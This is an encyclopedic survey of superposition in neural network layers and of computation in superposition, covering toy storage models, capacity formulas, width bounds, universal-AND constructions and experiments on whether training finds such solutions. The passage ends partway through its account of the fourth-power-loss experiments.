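# Superposition and computation in superposition in neural networks

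## How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

A neural network layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. For each input, a layer of width d produces d numbers, one per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text is in French" or "the image contains a dog". If each feature had its own neuron, the layer could represent at most d features. In superposition, each feature corresponds to a pattern across the neurons, and these patterns overlap, so the layer represents more than d. A layer computes in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions of sparse features than it has neurons. Features are sparse when only a few of them are active on any one input.

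Both ideas belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks do by their internal mechanisms. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observed that much work had gone into how models represent features in superposition and "comparatively less" into how models might compute on features in that form. They also left open whether the superposition hypothesis, the claim that real networks store features this way, is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". They hoped that work on computation in superposition would suggest better ways to decompose networks, or establish a bound on how many features a model can learn.

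### Features, directions and interference

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which shaped most later work, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they admitted it is slightly circular. Most theoretical work avoids the question by assuming a list of n features and studying how a layer could represent them.

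The usual assumption is that each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the layer, and that the layer's state h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the current value fᵢ of its feature:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model, gave early support to this idea. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

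A readout is the rule that recovers a feature's value from h. The simplest is the dot product of h with wᵢ, which returns exactly fᵢ if all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. But a space of d dimensions can hold only d such directions. Once n exceeds d, some directions must overlap, and the dot product returns fᵢ plus interference, an extra amount fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) for every other active feature j. Sparsity keeps interference tolerable because inactive features contribute nothing. Most words in most texts have nothing to do with Martin Luther King, so a direction for him rarely interferes with the readout of other features.

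Researchers arrived at the superposition hypothesis by trying to explain why many neurons, especially in language models, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, at least some of its neurons must be polysemantic.

Storing a feature means only that some readout can recover its value. Computing means producing a value that the layer did not hold before, such as whether a text is both in French and about cooking. Computing takes a nonlinear step and, for some families of functions, much more width than storage does.

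### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each take the value 0 or 1, and a layer with one dimension stores them as h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) reads out the first feature and ReLU(−h) reads out the second, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

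When only the first feature is active, h is 1. When only the second is active, h is −1, and when neither is active, h is 0. Both readouts are correct in all three cases. When both features are active, h is also 0, so no readout can distinguish this case from the one where neither is active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000, and the ReLU readouts account for about 99% of the variance of each feature.

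A linear readout does far worse. f₁ and f₂ each contribute half of the variance of h, so the best linear estimate of either feature explains half of its variance, however rare the features become. A linear probe, a weighted sum that researchers fit to activations to test for a feature, can therefore score badly on a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

An alternative is to give the dimension to f₁ and always guess 0 for f₂. This has an expected squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.0002 for the shared dimension. If each feature is active with probability p, the expected error is p without sharing and 2p² with sharing, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

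### What training does in a storage model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements without help. Their model squeezes n feature values into d dimensions and tries to rebuild them. With the values collected in a list x, the rebuilt list is

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, so Wx is the layer's state h. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction, and the bias b adds a constant to each result. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so *Toy Models of Superposition* uses synthetic data. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance Iᵢ, and training minimises the sum over features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

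Without the ReLU, the model stores only the d most important features. The reason is visible in an approximate form of its loss, which Elhage and colleagues adapted from earlier work on linear networks:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first sum reflects the benefit of representing features. A feature with no direction adds Iᵢ to the loss, and a feature with a direction of length one adds nothing. The second sum is interference, and because it squares the overlaps, a negative overlap does as much harm as a positive one. With two features and one dimension, keeping only the more important feature gives a loss of I₂, the importance of the other. Pointing the two in opposite directions removes that loss but adds I₁ + I₂ in interference. Shortening the directions helps, but at best it matches the loss from keeping one feature, and only when the two are equally important. Sparsity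 doesn't change this comparison. A single active feature already produces false readings on every feature it overlaps, so making all the features rarer shrinks both sums by the same factor.

The ReLU changes this. The total loss is a mixture of the losses on inputs with zero, one, two or more active features. With 20 features that are each active 1% of the time, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 16.5% have exactly one and only 1.7% have more. So the one-feature loss matters most, and for an active feature of value 1 it is

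Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The ReLU turns negative overlaps in the interference sum into zero, so they no longer cause error. A small positive overlap can also be removed if the bias is negative enough to push it below zero. The negative bias also lowers the readings of active features, which the trained models partly offset by adjusting the lengths of their directions. The remaining error comes from inputs with several features active at once. As features become rarer, these inputs become rarer much faster.

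The trained models behaved as this account predicts. With n = 20, d = 5 and importance falling as 0.7ⁱ, the linear model kept the top five features. The ReLU model did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in antipodal pairs, two features pointing in exactly opposite directions as in the example above. The less important features paired up first, and at high sparsity every stored feature shared its dimensions with others. A larger run with n = 80, d = 20 and importance falling as 0.9ⁱ gave essentially the same result. With five features in two dimensions, the model stored two at right angles when the features were dense, four as two antipodal pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%.

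### Phase changes and shapes

The switch from one arrangement to another is sudden. Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension, varying how often the features were active and how important the second was, from a tenth to ten times the importance of the first. They trained ten models for each setting and discarded the worst. The models represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in the one dimension, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. The researchers also calculated the exact loss for the three corresponding choices of W and found that the best choice changes where two loss curves cross. They call this a phase change, using the term loosely to mean a discontinuous change. Shi and colleagues report that a later calculation by Tom McGrath found a further regime in addition to these three. It occurs at low sparsity, where two important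 features point the same way and the model confuses them.

With more dimensions, the features form geometric arrangements. In models with n = 400 equally important features and d = 30, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had. For directions of length one, this fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all the features, itself included. Each member of an antipodal pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions 120 degrees apart have pairwise overlaps of −1/2, so each gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured values clustered at such fractions, which Elhage and colleagues matched to shapes: 3/4 to tetrahedra, 2/3 to triangles, 1/2 to pairs, 2/5 to pentagons and 3/8 to square antiprisms. Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how charges that repel each other settle on a sphere.

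A triangle lets a layer store three features in two dimensions, and each can be read perfectly when it is active alone. But if all three are active at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and the layer's activations are the same as if no feature were active. Elhage and colleagues thought such geometry might be "too elegant to be true" of anything beyond their toy model.

Interference can help when features are correlated, as real features such as "December" and "Christmas" tend to be. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of ReLU model to store which of 10,000 common words appear in chunks of Wikipedia text. When the layer was narrow, or when training penalised large weights, related words formed clusters and the months formed a ring, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", as it should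 when the two tend to occur together. Similar clusters and rings appear in real language models, and the polygons of the independent-feature model do not account for them. Sparse features still benefit from sharing dimensions, but keeping overlaps as small or as negative as possible is good advice only for features that are close to independent.

### How training divides a layer among features

The phase diagrams come from training runs and from a comparison of a few candidate solutions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found a model in which the optimal division has an exact formula. They define the capacity of feature i as

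Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

This is the same fraction of a dimension that Elhage and colleagues measured, written for directions of any length. It lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all the features add up to at most d. The optimal allocation divides this limited total by giving each small increase in capacity to the feature where it reduces the loss the most.

Their network does a small computation instead of rebuilding its input. The target is a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the network has to approximate it with d neurons that each square their input. For independent features with mean zero and variance one, the expected loss is

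(κ − 1) Σᵢ(|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴, which is large when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. As in the linear storage model, one sum rewards representing features and the other penalises overlap. The kurtosis sets the exchange rate between them. The best allocation, when κ is above 3, is

Cᵢ = (κ − 1)/(κ − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(κ − 3)

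with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. The number λ acts as a price for capacity, set so that the capacities add up to d. Features with vᵢ above λ get a whole dimension. Features with vᵢ below 2λ/(κ − 1) get nothing, and those in between share.

The two sums have equal weight at κ = 3, the value for a normal distribution. At or below that value, each feature gets either a full dimension or none. Sparsity raises the kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability p and its values when active are uniformly distributed around zero, κ is 1.8/p, so sharing a dimension becomes possible once features are active on fewer than 60% of inputs. If they are active on 1% of inputs, κ is 180, and features whose importance differs by a factor of almost 90 can share.

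The formula is specific to this model and its squaring neurons. In the ReLU storage model, capacities tend to stay near 1/2, whereas here they change smoothly with importance, and the features that share dimensions form one large overlapping group instead of many small polygons. In both models, the most important features get dedicated dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions over a range that depends on sparsity.

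### How many features fit

The toy models show when it helps for features to share dimensions, but not how many features can do so. The geometry of high-dimensional space gives part of the answer. If n directions are chosen at random in d dimensions, the probability that a given pair overlaps by more than a small amount μ falls exponentially with dμ². A width of order (log n)/μ² is therefore enough to keep every pair's overlap below μ. For a fixed μ, this means the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the width.

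Small overlaps between pairs can still add up when many features are active. Let k be the largest number of features active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1. The interference on any one readout is then at most kμ. To keep the error below ε, μ must be about ε/k, which requires a width of order k² log n for a fixed ε. No linear scheme can do much better. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), even if the readout directions differ from the storage directions.

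The proof uses the matrix of every readout's response to every feature. This matrix must be close to the identity, but its rank cannot exceed d. If d is too small, any sizeable group of features must contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. A theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has at least 2k others that interfere with it by this much. At least k of them shift its readout in the same direction, so an input that activates those k together produces an error greater than ε.

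Garg and colleagues also showed that adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not improve this bound. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU improved the estimated value. The lower bound concerns whether a readout can separate on from off for every allowed input, and in that example a plain threshold on h could already do so, except in a collision.

A readout that uses sparse optimization needs less width than a linear readout. From all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed h, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable feature directions, which can be chosen at random, this exactly recovers every input with up to k active features at a width of order k log(n/k). The dependence on k drops from roughly quadratic to linear. However, the readout must solve an optimization problem for each input, while a linear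 readout needs only one multiplication by a fixed matrix.

The k² requirement is also a worst-case figure, because it covers inputs whose active features are the ones that interfere most. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that when the directions are random, a width of order k log n is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability on a given set of active features, because interference comes with mixed signs and largely cancels. For a million features, ten active at once, an error below 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas in the two papers give a sufficient width of about 26,000 for the guarantee over all inputs and about 1,500 for a single noiseless input. The smaller figure is probably closer to what a network needs in ordinary use, though training does not choose directions at random, and an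 adversary could look for the combinations of features that interfere most.

These limits all apply to storage. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many readouts as neurons, so it cannot extract an exponential number of features one at a time and must do more with them than read each one out.

### Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Suppose each of two features occupies its own neuron, and we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original values. Scherlis and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both give this example.

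*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed with theory and experiments that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Random initial weights sometimes assign two features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap, for example under regularization (a penalty added to the loss) or noise in the neurons.

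The way researchers label neurons can also mislead. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes neurons that seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs share a word form. A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may be responding only to the word "bank".

For these reasons, Prieto and colleagues define superposition in terms of feature directions rather than individual neurons. The directions must overlap, and some decoder must recover each feature to within a stated error. Shi and colleagues add that the number of recoverable features must exceed d to justify saying that a layer holds more features than dimensions. This is easy to check in a toy model, where the experimenter chose the features, but the features of a trained language model are unknown. Researchers must first estimate them, often with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite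 a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions.

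## How shared neurons can compute more functions than there are neurons

The AND of two on-or-off features is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it exactly, as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The input to the ReLU is 1 when both features are active and 0 or −1 otherwise, so the ReLU returns 1 in the first case and 0 in the others. A layer that needs the AND of every pair could give each pair its own neuron, but that would take 499,500 neurons for a thousand features and about 500 billion for a million.

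In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed that far fewer neurons are enough when the features are sparse. They call computing all the pairs at once "universal AND". The paper expands the first part of a forum post by three of its four authors, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024).

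### Averaging over random subsets

In one construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds up their values, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU. Its output is positive only when at least two features in its subset are active, but the output does not show which ones. A readout estimates whether both features in a particular pair are active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

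Suppose features 1 and 2 occur together in three neurons, which read the subsets {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {1,2,5}. When features 1 and 2 are active, each neuron outputs 1, so their average is 1. When features 1 and 3 are active instead, only the neuron on {1,2,3} outputs 1, which gives a false reading of 1/3. If 100 neurons read both features 1 and 2, and only one of them also read feature 3, the false reading would be 1/100.

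To estimate the error with random subsets, suppose each of the d neurons reads each feature with probability p. About p²d neurons then read both features in a given pair, and a fraction p of those also read any given third feature. If k features are active and only one of them is in the pair, the average reading is p(k − 1) instead of 0. With a million neurons, p = 1% and ten active features, about 100 neurons read each pair, and the false reading is around 0.09, typically give or take 0.03. When both features in the pair are active, the reading is about 1.08.

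The number of features, n, does not appear in this estimate. It matters only because readings vary around their averages, so with more pairs, a large error in at least one reading becomes more likely. Hänni and colleagues guard against this by letting the number of neurons per pair grow as a power of log n. Their proof uses a width of order (log n)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed in any reading. The width is therefore polylogarithmic in n, meaning it grows only as a power of log n, while the number of pairs grows as n².

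### Why readings have to be accurate

Hänni and colleagues require every output to be readable within error ε, meaning that some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, differs from the correct value by less than ε on every allowed input. For their toy storage models, Elhage and colleagues required only a small average error.

A weaker and more common test is linear separability, which requires only that some weighted sum is always higher when the feature is on than when it is off. The gap can be arbitrarily small. Hänni and colleagues give the example of points in a square whose two coordinates run from −1 to 1, with the features "the first coordinate is positive" and "the second coordinate is positive". Both features are linearly separable. The points (0.001, 1) and (−0.001, 1) are almost identical, but the first feature is on for one and off for the other. A ReLU layer with fixed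 weights can magnify a difference between inputs only by a limited factor, so for points close enough to the boundary it can't give a reading near 1 on one side and near 0 on the other, either for a single feature or for the AND of the two.

In this example, the AND is linearly separable after a ReLU layer, although Hänni and colleagues make the stronger claim that it is not. The smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both are, and three ReLU neurons are enough to compute it. However, the gap between the true and false cases can be smaller than any given amount of interference. When neurons are shared, every layer adds some interference, so a feature with no guaranteed gap can be lost at the next layer.

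If two features can each be read to within ε, a neuron that adds their readings and subtracts 1 gives their AND to within 2ε. Later computations can use this result as an input, but the error can double at each step, so an error of 0.01 could reach 0.64 after six steps.

### Inputs that are themselves in superposition

The polylogarithmic width applies when each feature has its own input coordinate and only the computing neurons are shared. In a deep network, the input features would normally be in superposition too. The construction can handle this by replacing each exact feature value with a readout, but each neuron then picks up interference from every feature in its subset, including the inactive ones.

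For this case, the theorem in Hänni and colleagues' paper gives a width of about √n, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε, but the abstract gives n^(2/3). A rough count supports n^(2/3) for the random-subset construction. Each neuron takes input from about pn features, whose combined interference is about √(pnk/d). The construction sets p to about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, so the interference stays small only if d is well above n^(2/3).

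A layer with entirely random weights can still achieve the smaller width. Hänni and colleagues proved that if the weights come from a normal distribution and the biases are zero, all pairwise ANDs can be read to within an error of ε at a width of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The readout for a pair adds the activations of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those where the signs differ.

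A four-neuron example shows why this works. Suppose the neurons' weights on the two features are (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The readout adds the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts the other outputs and halves the result. When both features are active, the neurons output 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the readout gives 1. When only the first is active, they output 1, 0, 1 and 0, which cancel to give 0. The outputs also cancel when only the second is active. Other active features shift every neuron by a random amount, but in a wide layer these shifts nearly cancel. For a fixed k, this also works when the inputs are in superposition, and n can then grow as any fixed power of the width.

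Such a layer computes ANDs without any training, even if no later layer uses them. A linear probe that finds the AND of two concepts in a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain why probes can find arbitrary XORs in language models. The XOR of two features is 1 when exactly one of them is active. It equals x₁ + x₂ minus twice their AND, so a linear probe can read it from the same activations.

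### Error correction between layers

Hänni and colleagues place an error-correction layer after each layer of ANDs so that computations can run many layers deep. The error-correction layer re-encodes slightly wrong feature values with less error. Each feature has a random set of about √(d/k) neurons, each with a random sign. The layer reads every feature from the old encoding, adds +1 or −1 to the neurons of each active feature, and rounds each neuron to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2.

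The rounding uses ReLUs. The function 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3) is 0 for x below 1/3 and 1 for x above 2/3, so it removes any error smaller than 1/3 around 0 or 1. Adding several shifted copies gives a staircase function that does the same around each whole number in the range. Two active features that share a neuron cause no rounding error, because their sum fits in the range. Three or more can exceed it, but this happens rarely. The new encoding can be read to within about √(k/d), ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the size of the input error, as long as it was below the limit.

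With these layers, a network can emulate a Boolean circuit with n values at each step and a number of steps polynomial in n, if at most k values are 1 at any step. The network needs a width of about n^(2/3)k², again up to logarithmic factors, and two layers for each step of the circuit. The guarantee covers all but a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs. The exponent is again 2/3 because each neuron adds up the reading errors of all the features assigned to it, and rounding works only if the total stays below 1/3.

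### How much a network's weights can specify

Universal AND is one fixed task, but a network that can be trained to compute any chosen set of ANDs needs weights that specify which set. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) used this requirement to prove the first lower bounds on computation in superposition.

Counting the possible tasks gives a lower bound on the number of bits a network's weights must take up. Each task is to output the ANDs of N distinct pairs of features, chosen from n features, in a given order. There are M = n(n − 1)/2 pairs to choose from, so there are M(M − 1)…(M − N + 1) tasks. Each task needs its own setting of the weights, and B bits allow at most 2ᴮ settings, so B must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of tasks. This is of order N log N, and is about 18,900 bits for a thousand ANDs of a thousand features.

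A square weight matrix of width d has d² entries, so if each entry takes a constant number of bits, the width must be at least of order √(N log N). With a single matrix and one bit per weight, the example needs about 140 neurons. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function or the wiring, and it holds even when only two features are active at once. Adler and Shavit also extended it to networks that make some errors, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of an object.

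Under this bound, d neurons can compute at most about d²/log d outputs, whereas the number of features a layer can store may grow exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that nearly reaches the limit. For a fixed k, it computes any chosen list of N pairs without error, using order √N log N neurons and a constant number of layers. The design depends on how many outputs each feature affects. When no feature affects many outputs, the network sends both features in each pair to a small group of neurons for that output, and the groups for different outputs overlap.

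The polylogarithmic network for universal AND is much narrower than this lower bound, but the two results do not conflict. Universal AND is a single task, so no bits are needed to specify which task the network performs, and its weights can be random. The readouts select particular pairs, and their weights do not count towards the network's width. Adler and Shavit similarly explain that the earlier network has only its neurons in superposition, while their own setting also requires the inputs and outputs to be in superposition. A layer that passes a chosen list of ANDs to the next layer in compressed form must encode that choice in its weights. The error-corrected circuits of Hänni and colleagues do this, and their width of about n^(2/3) is above the lower bound.

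### Packing whole networks into a larger one

The same averaging works for more than logic gates. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) describe how to pack T small networks, or circuits, into one large network of width d. Each circuit has m neurons per layer, and at most k circuits are active on any input. Their construction corrects an earlier sketch in which errors grew too quickly from layer to layer.

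Each small neuron is copied onto several neurons of the large network, and a readout averages the copies. The assignment ensures that neurons from two different circuits share at most one large neuron. With S copies, another circuit can then disturb a reading by at most 1/S of its own signal. The number of circuits that fit is about

T ≈ d²/(k²m²)

up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000, m = 10 and k = 10, this gives 10,000 circuits, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons. The total number of weights in the small circuits cannot exceed the number in the large network, which agrees with the counting argument of Adler and Shavit.

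The largest errors appear only from the second layer on, so they don't arise in a toy model with a single computing layer. In the first layer, signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones. The large network still contains the inactive circuits' weights, which can carry the leaked signals back into the active circuits in the second layer. All T circuits can contribute to this error, not only the k active ones. Without suppression, errors would grow by a factor of about √(Tm/d) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network. Linsefors and Bushnaq prevent this growth by using the flat part of the ReLU, where a small disturbance leaves the output at zero.

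The calculation assumes that inactive circuits have all their neurons at zero and stay there under small disturbances, and that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. When Linsefors coded a small example by hand, details that the calculation had left open turned out to matter. For instance, the assumptions about inactive circuits require a negative bias, which the construction does not include. *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) eliminated the error when exactly one circuit is active, using a design that divides each layer into blocks of memory. The design does not directly extend to several active circuits.

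### Exact widths for reading pairs

Most of these results leave out constant factors. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, calculated the constants for a simpler problem. A vector of width d stores n features in random directions, and a random k of them are active. For each pair of features, a separate threshold unit tests whether both are active by adding their readings and comparing the sum with a threshold. Without interference, the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so 3/2 is a natural threshold.

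The width needed depends on what counts as success. One criterion is that the expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero, and the other is that all outputs are correct with probability approaching one. For a million features with ten active, the formulas give these approximate widths:

| Criterion | Threshold at 3/2 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to zero | 2,580 | 1,520 |
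| All outputs correct with high probability | 2,190 | 1,370 |

The expected number of errors is harder to control because errors come in clusters. An unusually high reading for one feature can cause errors in many of the pairs that include it, so a few draws with many errors can dominate the average. In an extreme simulated setting, Li and colleagues found that every output was correct in all 4,096 draws, although the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Far more pairs have one active member than two, so false positives are the greater danger, and raising the threshold slightly above 3/2 helps.

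These widths are first-order approximations that become exact only as k grows, and k = 10 is small. A finite-size formula in the same paper gives widths of about 1,460 for the 3/2 threshold and 740 for the best one at the centre of the transition to all-correct outputs, where failures are still common. The figures also assume that the active features are random. If an adversary could choose them after seeing the directions, the required width would be of order k² log n, as it is for worst-case storage.

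These widths exclude the roughly 500 billion threshold units in this example. The widths describe how compressed the inputs can be when each output has its own unit, while universal AND concerns how few neurons can make all the outputs readable.

### The theorems at realistic sizes

The theorems about shared neurons describe what happens as n becomes very large, and at realistic sizes their logarithmic factors can cancel the reduction in neurons. For example, suppose the universal AND width is (log n)⁸/ε², with natural logarithms, a constant factor of 1 and ε = 0.1. A million features would then need about 130 billion neurons, compared with 500 billion for one neuron per pair. A thousand features would need about 520 million, over a thousand times more than one per pair. These figures come from a proof that was not meant to be tight. The earlier example with a million neurons had modest typical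 errors, so an actual network would probably need far fewer neurons than the theorem's bound.

The dependence on k can increase the neuron count just as much. For a million features with ten active, n^(2/3)k² is one million, so the error-corrected circuits save no neurons compared with using one per gate, even before logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit's construction also assumes a fixed k, and their extension to larger values multiplies the number of neurons by about k2ᵏ log n. At k = 10, the factor k2ᵏ alone is 10,240.

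Most of the theory also treats features as either on or off. Hänni and colleagues note that real networks may use features with continuous values or more than two levels, and that a significant fraction of features may not be sparse. Linsefors and Bushnaq's packed circuits can process continuous values, but most of them must still be inactive on any given input.

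## Whether training produces computation in superposition

Hänni et al. and Adler and Shavit proved that suitable weights exist by constructing them, but their proofs do not show whether training would find them. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce a loss. It can end at a different solution, either because that solution has a lower loss or because the steps never reach a better one. The evidence on what training finds comes from toy networks small enough for researchers to inspect every weight.

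### Absolute values on shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues first tried a network whose hidden ReLU neurons only had to pass their inputs through. When the neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing. The researchers therefore switched to a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value, which two neurons can do exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

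The network computes h = ReLU(W₁x) and then y = ReLU(W₂h + b). The sparse inputs and the loss are the same as in the storage model, except that active values range from −1 to 1. With three features and six neurons, the network learned the exact solution, which uses two neurons per feature.

The main experiment had n = 100 features, with importance falling as 0.8ⁱ, and d = 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When the features were dense, each neuron was dedicated to a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and still computed useful approximations of their absolute values. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to stay dedicated while others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for one or more others.

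In one such network, Elhage and colleagues traced how two inputs shared a neuron. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and passes its activation to the first output with weight ½ and to the second with weight 2. If only x₂ is active, at −1, the activation is ½. The second output correctly receives 1, but the first receives an unwanted ¼. If only x₁ is active, at 1, the activation is 2. The first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 when it should be 0. The unequal weights make the interference small in one direction and large in the other.

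Another neuron then inhibits the second output whenever x₁ is positive. For example, it could compute ReLU(x₁) and feed the second output with weight −5. The total is then 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. Because the final ReLU removes any overshoot, the inhibition doesn't have to be exact. The second output can be wrong when both features are active. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it receives 5 − 5 = 0 when it should be 1, but sparse features are rarely active together.

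Elhage and colleagues increased sharing by making the features sparser. This also changed the task, so comparing the losses does not reveal how much extra computation the sharing made possible. A cleaner test would keep the task fixed and compare the trained network with the best possible network that does not share neurons between features.

### 100 ReLUs on 50 neurons

Braun and colleagues (2025) built a network that seemed to pass such a test. They used it to try out a method that splits a network's weights into components. The network has 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1, and a fixed random matrix gives each input a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this space and writes back to it, and a residual connection adds the layer's input directly to its output. The target for each input x is x + ReLU(x). The residual connection supplies x, so the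 neurons appear to have only the 100 ReLUs left to compute.

The baseline, called the naive solution, computes 50 of the 100 ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error than this on sparse inputs. It also responded to all 100 features in much the same way, using a combination of neurons for each. Braun and colleagues took these results as evidence that the network computed more ReLUs than it had neurons.

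Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, with typical overlaps of about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivers each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. If W is the embedding matrix, the final output contains WᵀWx instead of x, and the neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target is

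ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW

and I is the identity matrix. The extra term is linear and mixes the inputs with one another.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a plain one-layer network on this target and varied M. The network reproduced the original results, but with M = 0 it no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. The mixing might have served only to steer training towards a solution that also works on clean targets. To test this, they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training with M = 0. Its loss went straight back to the naive level.

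Replacing M with random numbers also gave an advantage, which grew as their standard deviation increased to about 0.03 and then shrank. The trained neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that I + M stretches the most. Shi and colleagues point out that these curves come from single runs without reported seeds or error bars. Bhagat and colleagues derived weights from M alone that reproduced the shape of the advantage but not its full size, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

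### Why squared error did not reward sharing

A clean target left so little to gain because, on inputs with one active feature, sharing neurons can match the naive solution under squared error but can't beat it. Suppose only one feature is active, with a positive value v. The neurons have no biases, so the output is v times a fixed list of 100 numbers, which should be 1 for the active feature and 0 for the others. The lists for all 100 features form a matrix that should equal the identity. But each list is a combination of the output weights of 50 neurons, so the matrix has rank at most 50 and must differ from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50. The naive solution has an error of exactly 50, because it is off by 1 on each of the 50 features it ignores.

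With mixing, the matrix to approximate for positive inputs becomes I + M, which stretches some directions more than others. A network can then reduce its error by dropping the 50 directions that matter least, which is consistent with the directions Bhagat and colleagues found. This reduction grows roughly in proportion to the size of M, while the error from mixing that the neurons cannot reproduce grows with the square of that size. This would explain why the advantage peaked at a moderate size of M.

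A higher power in the loss gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. Suppose a shared solution for 100 features outputs half the correct value for whichever feature is active, and about 0.05 instead of 0 for each of the other 99. When the active feature has value 1, its squared error is 0.25 and the others add about 0.25, for a total of about 0.5. The naive solution has an error of 0 on half the features and 1 on the other half, so its average is also 0.5. With fourth powers, the naive solution's average stays at 0.5, but the shared solution's total falls to about 0.063.

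### The network trained on fourth powers

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) made this change in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained 50 neurons without biases on 100 features, each active 2% of the time. The loss was the average fourth power of the error. Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers.

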